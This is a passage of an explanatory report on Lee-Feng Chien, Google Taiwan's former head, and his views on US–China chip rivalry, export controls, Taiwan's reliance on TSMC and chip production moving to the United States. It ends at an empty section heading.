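# Lee-Feng Chien on US–China technology rivalry and Taiwan's position in AI

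## Who is Lee-Feng Chien, and why does the US–China contest matter so much to Taiwan?

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰, also written Chien Lee-feng) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's Taiwan office from 2006 to 2020. Since then he has sat on company boards, advised Taiwan's government and spoken often, mostly in Chinese, about artificial intelligence (AI) and the island's economy. The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable AI systems. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips those systems need, meaning processors made with the newest manufacturing processes. US export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, limit which of these chips Chinese buyers can get. China also claims Taiwan as its territory. A decision about AI in Washington or Beijing can therefore change which customers a Taiwanese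 company may serve, and perhaps how safe the island is.

### From language research to company boards

Chien received his doctorate from National Taiwan University in 1991 for research on Chinese language models, according to his biography on a conference page, Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025). Language models were then statistical tools for estimating which words are likely to follow others, distant forerunners of the systems behind today's chatbots. From 1993 to 2006 he worked at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, rising from assistant research fellow to research fellow and serving as deputy director of its Institute of Information Science from 2003, according to *企業 AI 賦能與未來人才* (2026), a speaker's page from National Pingtung University of Science and Technology (NPUST). During those years he also taught information management at National Taiwan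 University and advised Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Appier (2020), a Taiwanese company that sells AI software to businesses, credited him with more than 100 papers on data search and processing when it announced that he had joined its board. The announcement lists him as a "director" at Academia Sinica, but NPUST's "deputy director" is probably correct, since a shareholder document from the computer maker ASUS also gives that title.

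He joined Google in 2006 as managing director and its first employee in Taiwan, according to Taiwan AI Academy's *生成式 AI 開啟的技術與產業革新* (2023). The academy's 2025 biography credits him with turning the office into the company's largest research and development centre in Asia. Speakers tend to supply their own conference biographies, so that claim calls for a little caution. The dates are more reliable because several independent organisations give the same ones.

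Appier announced his appointment as an independent director on 11 February 2020, shortly after he left Google. Independent directors sit on a company's board and supervise its managers, but take no part in running the company. By January 2026 he was also an independent director of four other companies on NPUST's list: ASUS, the chip designer Airoha, the food and retail group Uni-President and the travel-booking company KKday. He also represented the government's shares on the board of Chunghwa Telecom, served as an executive director of the Institute for Information Industry, a state-backed technology institute, and taught part-time at National Taiwan University.

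NPUST lists Chien as an adviser (顧問) to the Economic Development Committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, and a university press text from June 2026 uses the same title. Taiwan AI Academy's English biography lists him as a member. "Adviser" is better supported, and it suggests that he gives advice but has no part in making decisions.

The academy's 2023 and 2025 biographies put him on the board of iKala, another Taiwanese AI company, but the January 2026 list of his current posts doesn't include it. He had probably left the board by then, although the list may be incomplete.

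Several of these positions are relevant to his advice. ASUSTeK's *2025 Annual General Shareholders Meeting Handbook* (2025) includes among the company's strategic goals a larger business in AI servers, the computers built around AI chips for data centres. The handbook was prepared before Chien was elected to the board, for a term running from May 2025 to May 2028. It lists him as holding no ASUS shares, so his interest there is that of a board member, not an owner. It also gives his occupation as partner at Taiwan Leap Venture, an investment firm, and the academy's biography says he co-founded an angel fund, which invests in very young companies. Appier earns more when other businesses adopt AI, and ASUS earns more when demand for servers grows. When he tells Taiwanese businesses where the opportunities in AI are, he is therefore discussing markets in which companies he helps supervise are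 selling, though nothing in the record shows that he has shaped his advice to suit either company. His seat at Chunghwa Telecom and his role with the cabinet also make him something of an insider when he judges government policy.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Engineers at a US company such as Nvidia design an AI chip's circuits and test them in software. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

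The foundry prints the circuits layer by layer onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer holds many chips, and some fail. A foundry with a high yield, the share of chips that work, can supply more chips at a lower cost. Another factory, or another part of the same company, then does the packaging. It cuts up the wafer, joins each processor to memory chips and seals them into a unit with outside connections. After testing, a server maker mounts the units on boards, adds power, cooling and networking, and fills the racks that go to the data centre. A large share of those racks go to the United States, which has more than 4,000 data centres.

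Taiwan is strongest in the middle of this chain. Factories on the island make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to *All-In on AI* (2026), an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Logic chips perform calculations rather than store data. The 90% figure covers only chip manufacture, not packaging or server assembly, and Stimson does not give a source for it. Taiwanese companies build most of the world's AI servers, but they do some of that work in factories abroad, so the island's share of server production differs from the companies' share.

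Taiwan's chip industry is hard to copy elsewhere because so much of it is close together. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies there in design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, and a rival location would need the same specialised equipment and a steady supply of workers with the same skills. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but US customers will depend on Taiwan for most of their chips for some time.

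Taiwan dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, but it cannot make them without foreign suppliers, including China, the country that threatens it. Besides the Dutch machines, its factories need the minerals gallium and germanium, which come almost entirely from Chinese companies, and helium, of which Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. The war in Iran halted Qatar's production in 2026.

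### Export controls in Washington, Taipei and Beijing

The United States introduced broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023 and December 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, explains how they work in its early 2025 issue brief, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

The first version of the rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the speed of data exchange matters almost as much as calculating speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits because it exchanged data more slowly. Later versions of the rules restricted chips mainly by calculating speed.

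The controls also cover chipmaking machines, with the tightest limits on ASML's extreme ultraviolet equipment, and restrict the help that US citizens and companies may give to advanced chip factories in China. The December 2024 update widened US authority over equipment from other countries. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by ICLE, thought this authority could cover chipmaking tools from any company in the world.

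The foreign direct product rule is the US export control that matters most to Taiwan. It claims US government authority over foreign-made goods if they contain American technology or if the factory used American equipment to make them. TSMC uses such equipment, so it cannot accept a Chinese customer's order for a restricted AI chip, even if it would make the chip in Taiwan.

The controls have had a mixed effect on China. By July 2022 SMIC, China's leading foundry, was selling chips made with a 7-nanometre process, without using any extreme ultraviolet machines. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller is newer; Taiwan was at 3 nanometres when ICLE wrote.) But the controls kept SMIC's output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1,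 a model that competed with one of OpenAI's best at the time. Its engineers had worked around the H800's slow connections by setting aside 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

ICLE's brief predates the second Trump administration's main decisions on chip sales, so it explains how the system works but not what Nvidia may ship to China in December 2026. Controls were generally tightening by mid-2026, according to TechNews' *中國是否對我經濟脅迫，不再是政府加強管制出口中國晶片的考量* (2026), a Taiwanese technology press report of 12 June. President Trump had met Xi Jinping and invited him to the United States, yet restrictions on China had not loosened. The US defence department had just updated its list of Chinese military companies, which covered 80 parent companies and 188 Chinese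 entities. The list identifies companies that Washington distrusts but does not itself ban exports to them.

Taiwan's government has also been tightening its own control over chip exports to China. According to the headline of the TechNews report, this policy no longer depends on whether Beijing is putting economic pressure on the island. If so, Taipei now treats chip sales to China as a standing security matter instead of responding to particular Chinese acts. Taiwan also moved closer to Washington in January 2026, when the two governments issued a joint statement on Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain, although Taiwan had not signed the declaration itself.

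China has its own export controls. It has restricted exports of critical minerals as leverage in its dispute with the United States, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing for the sale of the video app TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation and several other AI techniques to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to transfer abroad. The technology rules cover software and know-how leaving China, so they affect Taiwan's factories far less directly than the mineral controls do.

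Analysts disagree about whether American controls make Taiwan safer. Many Taiwanese speak of a silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for the island's chips deters an attack or secures foreign help. ICLE describes two ways the controls could weaken it. China has less to lose from a war that destroys TSMC's factories if it already cannot buy their best chips. And if China has to build its own chip industry, it may no longer need Taiwan's, even if Washington later lifts the ban. According to Stimson's analysis, the more American companies invest in AI, the more the United States has to lose if Taiwan falls. Both analyses can be right, in which case the controls lower China's stake in peace while AI raises America's stake in Taiwan's defence, and the outcome depends on which government's calculation matters more in a crisis.

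### What Chien's public record consists of

Chien has expressed his views on these matters mainly in talks and interviews, and most people know them through secondhand accounts. Recordings are the best evidence. One example is *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？*, a podcast episode from the Taiwanese business magazine Business Next (數位時代), released on 27 November 2026, eight days after he spoke at the Meet Taipei start-up event. However, the episode is about founding companies, not US–China relations.

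Press reports address the subject more directly but are further removed from Chien's own words. A typical example is TechNews' *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大！* (2026). Chien spoke at a Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forum on 21 July 2026, the magazine Wealth (財訊) reported on his talk, and TechNews republished the article four days later. Such a report is good evidence that he raised a topic and roughly what he thought about it, but weaker evidence of his exact wording or how sure he was, because a reporter chose what to keep and an editor wrote the headline.

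Texts from the organisations that invite him need more care. *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026), published by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社), carries the label of the agency's release service, so the host, China Medical University, apparently supplied it. The long, admiring text quotes some of Chien's sentences directly but gives figures for Taiwan's stock market outside the quotation marks, so readers cannot tell whether the figures came from him or from the university's writer.

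There is little English-language coverage of Chien, and it relies on translation. In *Lessons from TSMC*, Jing and Strom reported his view of US tariffs for the trade publication DIGITIMES in May 2025, opening with a paraphrase. The date matters as much as the wording, because they were writing before Taiwan and the United States signed their trade agreement in January 2026.

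## Does Chien think the rivalry helps Taiwan or endangers it?

Chien thinks the rivalry both helps and endangers Taiwan, though published accounts of his talks give far more space to the opportunity than to the danger. Since 2023 he has argued that Taiwan profits from AI because it sells the hardware everyone else needs. In 2024 he warned that this profit comes largely through one company, and in June 2026 he still counted geopolitics among Taiwan's risks.

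### An early winner that leans on one company

Chien gave the optimistic half of his view in a 2023 radio interview: "The whole world is mining, while Taiwan gets to sell the shovels." The quotation is translated from the programme notes, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」?* (2023). A shovel seller earns money whichever miner strikes gold, as TSMC does whichever customer's chips run the best AI model. According to the notes, Chien saw Taiwan's complete AI chip supply chain as a chance to reverse a long slump in which the island had trailed Japan in digital development.

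Chien told an AI forum in Taipei in March 2024 that Taiwan was one of the economies gaining most from AI, the Taipei Times reported. Computers had long relied on central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. AI needs graphics processing units, which carry out many calculations at once, and Taiwan's factories are crucial to making them. He also saw opportunities for Taiwan's PC makers in AI servers. But he warned that reliance on "one single industry or even one single company" was a top risk factor. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying, alongside this warning, that TSMC's market value almost equalled Taiwan's annual gross domestic product.

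The danger Chien described was economic, and the newspaper's account does not connect it to China. A slump in AI spending could do the damage even if relations across the Taiwan Strait were calm. The rivalry makes the danger worse because a blockade or a new US trade rule would hit the same company.

Chien raised a second weakness at the forum. A Bloomberg ranking of how much countries stood to benefit from AI had put Taiwan 14th of 33, ahead of Japan and China, mainly for its ability to adapt. He took this to mean that an economy built on manufacturing had so far absorbed AI's impact better than economies with more office work. But Taiwan scored much lower on innovation and on diffusion, meaning how widely people use the technology. So Taiwan was earning money from AI without using it much, which worried him all the more because he thinks data will matter more than chips.

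### How much of Taiwan's economy is TSMC?

TSMC's market value has grown faster than Taiwan's GDP since March 2024, when the company was worth nearly 100% of a year's GDP. Shih Jun-ji (施俊吉), an economist and former vice premier, put its value at NT$35.92 trillion in *大到不能倒的台積電* ("TSMC, too big to fail"), his slides for a conference on 10 December 2025. By the end of 2025, the company was therefore worth about 141% of Taiwan's 2024 GDP of NT$25.55 trillion, or 134% of the NT$26.89 trillion forecast for 2025.

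This doesn't mean that TSMC produces more than the rest of Taiwan combined. Market value is the price of a share times the number of shares at one moment, and it reflects the profits investors expect over many years. GDP is the value that everyone in Taiwan adds in a single year. Dividing one by the other is like dividing the price of a house by its owner's salary. If TSMC's share price halved tomorrow, the ratio would drop to about 70%, but the factories would still make as many chips next week.

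Shih's slides contain the numbers for some better measures:

| Measure | TSMC's size |
|---|---|
| Market value compared with 2024 GDP (stock against flow) | 141% |
| A year's revenue (NT$2.89 trillion) compared with GDP | 11% |
| A year's taxes (NT$233.4 billion) compared with Taiwan's corporate income tax | 22% |
| Share of the stock market's total value | 43%, up from 35% in July 2024 |

The revenue figure compares two flows, so it is fairer, but it is still too high. GDP counts only the value a company adds, and revenue includes the cost of the chemicals and electricity it buys. Profit gives a rough minimum. TSMC earned a net profit of NT$374.68 billion on revenue of NT$868.46 billion in the last quarter of 2024, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, in a year when GDP was about NT$24.62 trillion by an earlier estimate. A quarter of that GDP is NT$6.16 trillion. TSMC's share for those three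 months was therefore somewhere between 6%, its profit, and 14%, its revenue, if one ignores the part of its output that came from factories abroad. (The newspaper's own figure of 3.5% divides one quarter's revenue by a whole year's GDP.)

Exports and growth are better indicators of reliance on a single industry. Chips and electronics made up nearly 75% of Taiwan's exports by late 2025, up from about 50% five years earlier. The economy grew 8.63% in 2025, according to the technology site Silicon Canals. Before the year was over, Taiwan's central bank had forecast growth above 7%, the fastest since 2011, in *近期 AI 發展趨勢對台灣經濟成長影響與 Dot-com泡沫成因之比較* (2025), and attributed much of it to AI demand for semiconductors and servers. Neither growth figure separates TSMC's contribution from that of the server makers.

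Chien's warning holds on all these measures, though the GDP comparison exaggerates it. Taiwanese savers would probably feel the stock-market share first. In July 2026 he was more hopeful, saying that three other Taiwanese companies had joined TSMC among the world's 150 most valuable, according to TechNews. That reduces Taiwan's reliance on one company, but it does much less to reduce reliance on one industry if, as the context suggests, the three also make hardware.

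### Taking the orders China loses

By spring 2025 Chien saw the rivalry as a source of business for Taiwan. TSMC had announced a further US$100 billion of investment in the United States, and President Trump's tariffs were still unsettled. Washington was also trying to remove the "red supply chain", the Taiwanese term for suppliers based in or controlled from China, from sensitive products. In a radio interview summarised by 紀 and 張 in *1%使用者擁99%資源?* (2025), Chien argued that Taiwan should use that effort to offer Taiwan-made goods to countries around the world. They describe this as 借力使力, turning someone else's force to your own advantage, though the phrase may not be Chien's own. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published the piece on 30 April 2025.

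The argument is that a customer who has to drop a Chinese supplier needs another one, and Taiwanese companies already make many kinds of electronics. They can also benefit from TSMC's fame. Chien compared TSMC to Nokia, the phone maker through which many Taiwanese first heard of Finland, and thought TSMC's new visibility would also make it easier for Taiwanese companies to buy foreign ones.

Washington will decide how long this lasts. The orders could shrink if the United States and China reached a trade deal, and Taiwan would have little say in it. Taiwan-made products can also contain Chinese materials, so a strict American rule about Chinese content could apply to them too.

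Trade figures since the interview only partly support his idea. Taiwan's exports grew strongly in 2025, but metals, machine tools and plastics stagnated or shrank while the share of chips and electronics kept rising. Some of those electronics may well have replaced Chinese products, though the totals don't show how many. The boom had not spread to Taiwan's older industries, so it left the island more exposed to the risk Chien had named a year earlier.

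### "Luckiest" on earth, with a deadline

Chien made his most optimistic remark on 25 June 2026, at the start of a talk at China Medical University: "No one on earth is luckier than the Taiwanese." The university's release, which 中央社 carried, has the sentence in quotation marks, so it is probably close to what he said.

The release's writer then states, without quoting Chien, that Taiwan has benefited from US–China geopolitics and from a surge in demand for AI hardware, and that the total value of its stock market has soared to NT$134 trillion from "20-odd trillion" after the pandemic.

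The university's writer also says that Taiwan now commands three to four times its former resources, but a rise from 20-odd trillion to 134 trillion is roughly fivefold to sevenfold. Shih's figures imply that the whole market was worth about NT$84 trillion in December 2025. If he and the writer were measuring the same market, nearly half of the increase came in about six months. If TSMC still made up 43% of the market in June, the company was worth around NT$58 trillion, a little over twice the 2025 GDP forecast. Such a fast rise could quickly reverse, and the release offers no evidence of how much of it was due to geopolitics.

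Chien himself was more guarded at a trade show in Taipei the day before. He said that strong demand for AI hardware and the makeup of Taiwan's population had opened a "golden decade" (傅, 2026, *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了！台灣少子化有解，但錯過這波就錯過黃金十年*). He granted that geopolitics, the concentration of industry and the "five shortages" (Taiwanese shorthand for too little land, water, power, labour and skilled staff) were real risks. But he thought people should pay more attention to how few foreigners work in Taiwan. He also said that those who don't seize the opportunity now will find it gone in five years.

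He also returned to his comparison with selling shovels to miners, adding that suppliers have to make the shovels efficient and cheap, because miners who can't make a living won't buy them. Taiwan's luck therefore depends on whether its customers' customers find AI worth paying for. Chien expected they would. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks, process far more text than a chatbot answering single questions, and he cited industry forecasts that running finished models would account for most demand for computing power by 2030.

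In the university talk, Chien called the hardware boom only an entry ticket, and by 19 November 2026 he was describing its limits again. He told founders at Meet Taipei that global business from Taiwan mostly involves hardware because the island has a full network of hardware suppliers and little support for pure software. According to 數位時代, he considered this both an advantage and a constraint.

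Chien's warning became less prominent over three years, even though the risk grew. In 2024 he treated dependence on TSMC as a top risk. By mid-2026 concentration was one item on a list, and he spent more of his time on what Taiwan should do with the money.

### Chien on export controls and Chinese AI

As of early December 2026, no public statement by Chien has turned up on US export controls, Nvidia's sales to China, DeepSeek or Chinese companies' open models, which anyone can download and run. He may have discussed these topics somewhere. He hopes to replace Chinese suppliers and spent years at an American company, but neither fact shows whether he wants the controls tightened, loosened or removed.

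The controls still matter to his argument because, if Chinese factories could make competitive AI chips in large numbers, Taiwan would no longer be the main place to buy them.

### Have the controls slowed China?

They probably have, at least in chip manufacturing. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the White House, makes the most detailed case in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from autumn 2025. He favours the controls, so his conclusions need checking, but he shows his arithmetic.

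McGuire starts from total computing power, which is the number of chips times the power of each. On paper, the best chip from China's Huawei, the Ascend 910C, roughly matched Nvidia's H100, which was then three years old. Nvidia's newest chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. The US Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a press report implied about 300,000. Nvidia was making around 5 million. Using the higher Huawei figure, Nvidia made about 17 times as many chips, each four times as powerful, for a lead of nearly 70 to 1. Some analysts believed Huawei could make millions, but even at 2 million, Nvidia's lead would be 10 to 1.

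McGuire expected the gap to widen. Huawei's published plans included no chip better than the 910C until late 2027, when Nvidia's new chip should be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia's total output that year, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. McGuire calculated that making them would take 11 million wafers, assuming that 30% of chips would come out of the factory working and that 75% would survive packaging. That is about two-thirds of the wafers TSMC makes in a year for all its customers.

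The comparison most relevant to Taiwan is between Huawei's chips before and after it lost access to TSMC. In 2019 Huawei had designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. McGuire says that after the cut-off Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced one that was substantially worse. Huawei's engineers could evidently design a leading chip, but they lacked a factory like TSMC's. But McGuire also says that TSMC made many of the processors inside Huawei's newer chips and that these processors reached China illegally, so part of Huawei's recovery came from Taiwan.

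In June 2026 McGuire still considered the controls one of the best ways to "slow down China's AI economy", but he worried that Chinese companies could get around them. At a Taipei forum covered by Focus Taiwan's *U.S.-China tech rivalry hinges on innovation, industrial power* (2026), he named chip smuggling and remote access, which lets companies use restricted chips over the internet without owning them. He was repeating his earlier view, so this adds little independent support, and his production figures are now a year old.

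Critics of the controls mostly argue about their long-term effects. Jack Gold, a technology analyst, told the news agency AFP that Washington was "handing China a big win" (Taipei Times, April 2025). Once Chinese chips are competitive, he argued, China will sell them worldwide, and American companies will struggle to win those customers back. TSMC, which manufactures for those companies, would also lose orders. Later in 2025, Beijing barred its large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the ban as a sign that China had advanced enough to do without American designs. But Beijing might also impose such a ban to guarantee customers for domestic chips that buyers would not yet choose for themselves, so the ban is better evidence of the government's aims than of what Chinese factories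 can make.

Gold and McGuire could both be right. The controls may hold China back for years and still push it towards self-sufficiency.

US policy has also moved back and forth. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful AI chip, and in early 2026 it was moving to allow the stronger H200, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. McGuire thinks this approach distorts the evidence, because if Washington permits only chips slightly better than China's best, American chipmakers gain by exaggerating how good China's are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that China was "nanoseconds behind", and McGuire agreed with his interviewer that this was "patently false".

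Either policy can be good for TSMC's orders for now. Tight controls keep Chinese competitors small, and looser ones let Nvidia sell more chips that TSMC makes. McGuire estimates that well over half of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Over the next few years, Chien's optimism is therefore more likely to prove wrong because American companies decide they have bought enough chips than because of competition from Huawei.

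## Would Taiwan lose its leverage if chip production moved to the United States?

Taiwan would lose some leverage, but probably not much before 2030. TSMC's American factories are years from replacing its factories in Taiwan, and in mid-2026 the AI chips it made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Chien argued in spring 2025 that Taiwan could give up some production as long as it kept the expertise, and events since then mostly support the business side of his argument. He did not address whether the United States would still defend Taiwan if it needed Taiwanese chips less.

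### Chien's case for building in America

Chien made his argument in the radio interview that 紀 and 張 summarised in April 2025. President Trump had announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods that month. Chien reasoned that if Taiwan and even Southeast Asia ended up with high tariffs, Taiwanese companies could only build factories in the United States. Companies usually avoid a tariff on Taiwan by producing in Southeast Asian countries such as Vietnam, but this doesn't work if those countries face high tariffs too.

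Chien saw advantages in producing more in America. "But why not?" he asked. Taiwan is short of the energy and workers that factories need, and he thought the move would ease those shortages. He also expected it to push the island towards software and services, a change he already wanted. Jing and Strom reported a similar view the following month, contrasting economists' talk of a global crisis with Chien's belief that the tariffs offered manufacturers an opportunity.

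Chien thought a complete move to the United States was very unlikely, despite fears that Taiwan would lose TSMC, popularly nicknamed the "sacred mountain that protects the nation". He said most suppliers for Nvidia's B200 servers were in Taiwan, many companies earned too little to produce in America, and hundreds of thousands of skilled workers lived on the island. He also said he had not seen many companies move that fast in the 20 years since he joined Google.

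The two parts of this argument conflict, because moving less production frees less electricity and labour. Chien's argument works best for a partial move, large enough to satisfy Washington but small enough to keep the supplier network intact, but Taiwan does not control how much production moves.

### Was America the only path left?

The US tariff on Taiwanese goods, which Chien worried about, fell to 15% under the trade deal of January 2026, and Taiwanese technology companies agreed to invest at least US$250 billion in the United States, according to DW's *美台談成關稅下修至15% 台灣在美取得兩項最惠待遇* (2026). Taiwan's government promised another US$250 billion in credit for those companies. The industry consultant Peng explains that the 15% is a ceiling that already includes ordinary import duties.

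Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged an extra 25% tariff on certain high-performance chips, with exemptions for uses that include American data centres, according to 理財周刊's *川普再喊台灣晶片課200%重稅* (2026), an article for investors. Under the trade deal, a Taiwanese chipmaker building a factory in the United States can import a quota of chips free of this tariff during construction. It earns a further quota, based on the new capacity, once the factory is finished.

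Trump has threatened much higher tariffs. At a rally in Dallas on 9 September 2026 he said Taiwan would have to pay "100%, 200%, 50%", whatever the number, to sell chips in America. In November he told CNBC that the rate would reach 200% in two years, 三立新聞網's *川普再嗆台灣* (2026) reported. 理財周刊 told its readers not to confuse a campaign speech with the tariffs in force. But a week before the rally the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed that a new round of chip tariffs was in preparation, and that companies producing in America would not pay them. A separate US investigation into excess industrial capacity could raise the 15% rate to 25% if Taiwan misses its targets, according to TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25%*. Chien's condition could therefore still be met.

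Even in 2025, though, companies had more choices than he acknowledged. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Impacts of Trump's Tariffs on Taiwan* (2025) found that tariffs were moving production mainly to cheaper and safer places such as Southeast Asia. An expert quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan an indispensable partner amid global supply chain shift* (April 2026) described other Taiwanese companies combining mass production in Mexico with high-end work in the United States. The Taipei Times reported that some machine-tool makers considered giving up the American market and selling in Europe and Asia instead. They could consider this because only 17.2% of Taiwan's machine-tool exports went to the United States.

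AI hardware makers have no such alternative, because so many of their buyers are American. Chien's claim fits this industry best, and it may soon apply to more of the industry. In August 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly planning to extend the chip tariffs to finished products, including AI servers, which would pressure assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta to expand in the United States.

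There is little sign so far that American factories have eased Taiwan's shortages of power and labour. Chien still counted both among the island's real risks in June 2026. Building abroad can at first worsen the shortage of skilled workers by drawing some of them overseas. Chen Jian-bang (陳健邦), a former TSMC vice-president, told the Taiwan FactCheck Center's radio programme in 2025 that the United States would not need Taiwanese to come over if Americans could build such plants themselves. Relief would come later, if TSMC built factories in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan.

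### How much has moved?

TSMC's first Arizona factory began mass production in the last quarter of 2024. The second should follow in the second half of 2027, and the third is under construction. Early work began in 2026 on a fourth factory and on the company's first American plant for advanced packaging. In July the US government announced that TSMC's total American investment would rise from US$165 billion at the start of the year to US$265 billion, for 12 planned chip factories, packaging plants and research facilities. Trump was due to speak at the groundbreaking for another factory on 4 December, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026), and he has mentioned a possible project in Texas.

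The plans are large, but the main result so far is one working factory. The Stimson Center noted in May 2026 that the factory reportedly had high yields. In October 2025 it produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation of AI chips that includes the B200. David Feith, a former technology official on the US National Security Council, told a Taipei forum in June 2026 that those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging and other steps, the Taipei Times reported. He rejected rumours that America would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months. Until the Arizona packaging plant opens, a blockade of Taiwan would delay chips made in America too.

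American officials want much more, but they measure it in different ways. The Stimson Center describes the goal as making 40% of the advanced chips that the United States needs by the end of Trump's term. Another demand was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier and chief tariff negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said in a television interview in February 2026 that she had told Washington this was "impossible", because Taiwan had built its network of chip companies over decades and could not relocate it. In July Trump went further and predicted that the United States would have 50% of the world chip market before he left office.

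Moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity to the United States would take far more production than making 40% of the advanced chips American customers need. If those customers buy 60% of the world's advanced chips, 40% of their needs would be 24% of world production. Taiwan makes about 90% of these chips, so 40% of its capacity would be 36% of world production. The smaller goal also leaves room for Taiwan to grow. If demand keeps rising, TSMC could meet it with new factories in Arizona without closing any at home. The construction dates support Cheng, although she was bargaining in public and had reason to sound firm. Only the first two factories are likely to be in mass production before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless the third is built faster than the second.

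Taiwan has also kept the newest manufacturing processes. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2021 that a new process has to start in Taiwan, near the research teams, because engineers must work closely with them when it first goes into mass production, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網. His successor, C.C. Wei, said in early 2025 that the American factories would trail the Taiwanese ones, according to T0@st in *TSMC CEO Believes American Foundries Will Trail Behind Primary Taiwanese Sites*. By then, however, Taiwan's government had relaxed its limits on taking the latest processes abroad. TSMC also plans a research centre in the United States. If new processes stay in Taiwan because the researchers are there, this centre could matter more in the long run than another factory.

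### Suppliers and thin margins

Later evidence supports Chien's point about suppliers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell, has nearly two million components per system, and about 150 Taiwanese partners make them in more than 350 factories. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave these figures in Taipei in June 2026, according to Richard Brown's column for TVBS. The figures cover Taiwanese companies, so some of the factories may be outside Taiwan. Final assembly is the easiest stage to move, and it has been leaving Taiwan. An analyst cited by Taiwan News said that many large Taiwanese manufacturers had already started moving AI server assembly to the United States by April 2025.

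His point about earnings depends on how much more it costs to produce in America, which is disputed even within one research firm. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, put the extra cost of making chips there at less than 10%, while his company's cost model showed a wafer costing more than twice as much. Hutcheson compared two imaginary factories of the same size and age with the same equipment. A real newcomer has to compete with established plants such as TSMC's huge Fab 18 in Tainan, so the high figure is closer to what a company would pay today, while the low one better reflects the effect of American conditions.

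TSMC can afford to move some production to the United States, but many of the companies around it cannot follow unless their customers pay more. Margins of 20 to 25% are typical of the exporters that the Taipei Times described in April 2025. A company with a 20% gross margin spends $80 to make something it sells for $100. If moving raises its costs by 10%, it keeps $12 instead of $20, and if costs rise by half, it loses $20 on every sale. TSMC has far more room. Its net profit in late 2024 was 43% of revenue, and 三立新聞網 reported an estimate in July 2026 that American pressure could cut its gross margin by up to 4%. This difference supports Chien's prediction of a partial move. It also means that tariffs could hurt the smaller companies most.

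### What the Nanjing factory can and cannot prove

Chien's best-known evidence that Taiwan can keep control from a distance is TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China. TSMC could not send engineers there during the pandemic, so it managed the plant remotely, and by his account the share of good chips went up. He said Mark Liu called this keeping "the brain in Taiwan", and concluded that TSMC only needed to keep control of the software. Chien is the only source for both the improvement and Liu's phrase. They are plausible, since much of the work in a chip factory is adjusting machines according to measurements that engineers can read anywhere.

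Nanjing was an easy case, though, because engineers had solved most of the problems with its processes years earlier. In 2021 it was making 16-nanometre chips and adding a line for 28-nanometre ones, when TSMC was already installing capacity for 5 and 3 nanometres in Taiwan. The plant brought in only about 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to heise's *Fab in China*. Liu's explanation of why new processes start in Taiwan suggests that remote control would work much less well for the chips that matter most to AI.

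A company can also run a factory without controlling its future. TSMC's Nanjing factory uses American equipment, and for years a US waiver called validated end-user status let suppliers ship it without separate approvals. The US withdrew the waiver from 31 December 2025, which would have required suppliers to apply for individual approvals, Fortune (2025) reported. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reports that the US Commerce Department instead gave TSMC an annual licence covering all the suppliers. Production continued, but TSMC now needs permission every year. US officials also indicated that they would license what existing plants in China needed to keep running, but not expansion or upgrades, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

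Engineers in Taiwan may decide how TSMC's Nanjing plant makes its chips, but US officials control whether it can make better ones. Beijing also has power over the plant because it is on Chinese soil. In Arizona, the US government would have both kinds of power, over the plant's upgrades and as the government of the country where it stands. TSMC could keep the know-how and profits there, as Chien expects, but Taiwan's government could not order the factory to favour Taiwanese customers or stop supplying American ones.

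### The dispute over the silicon shield

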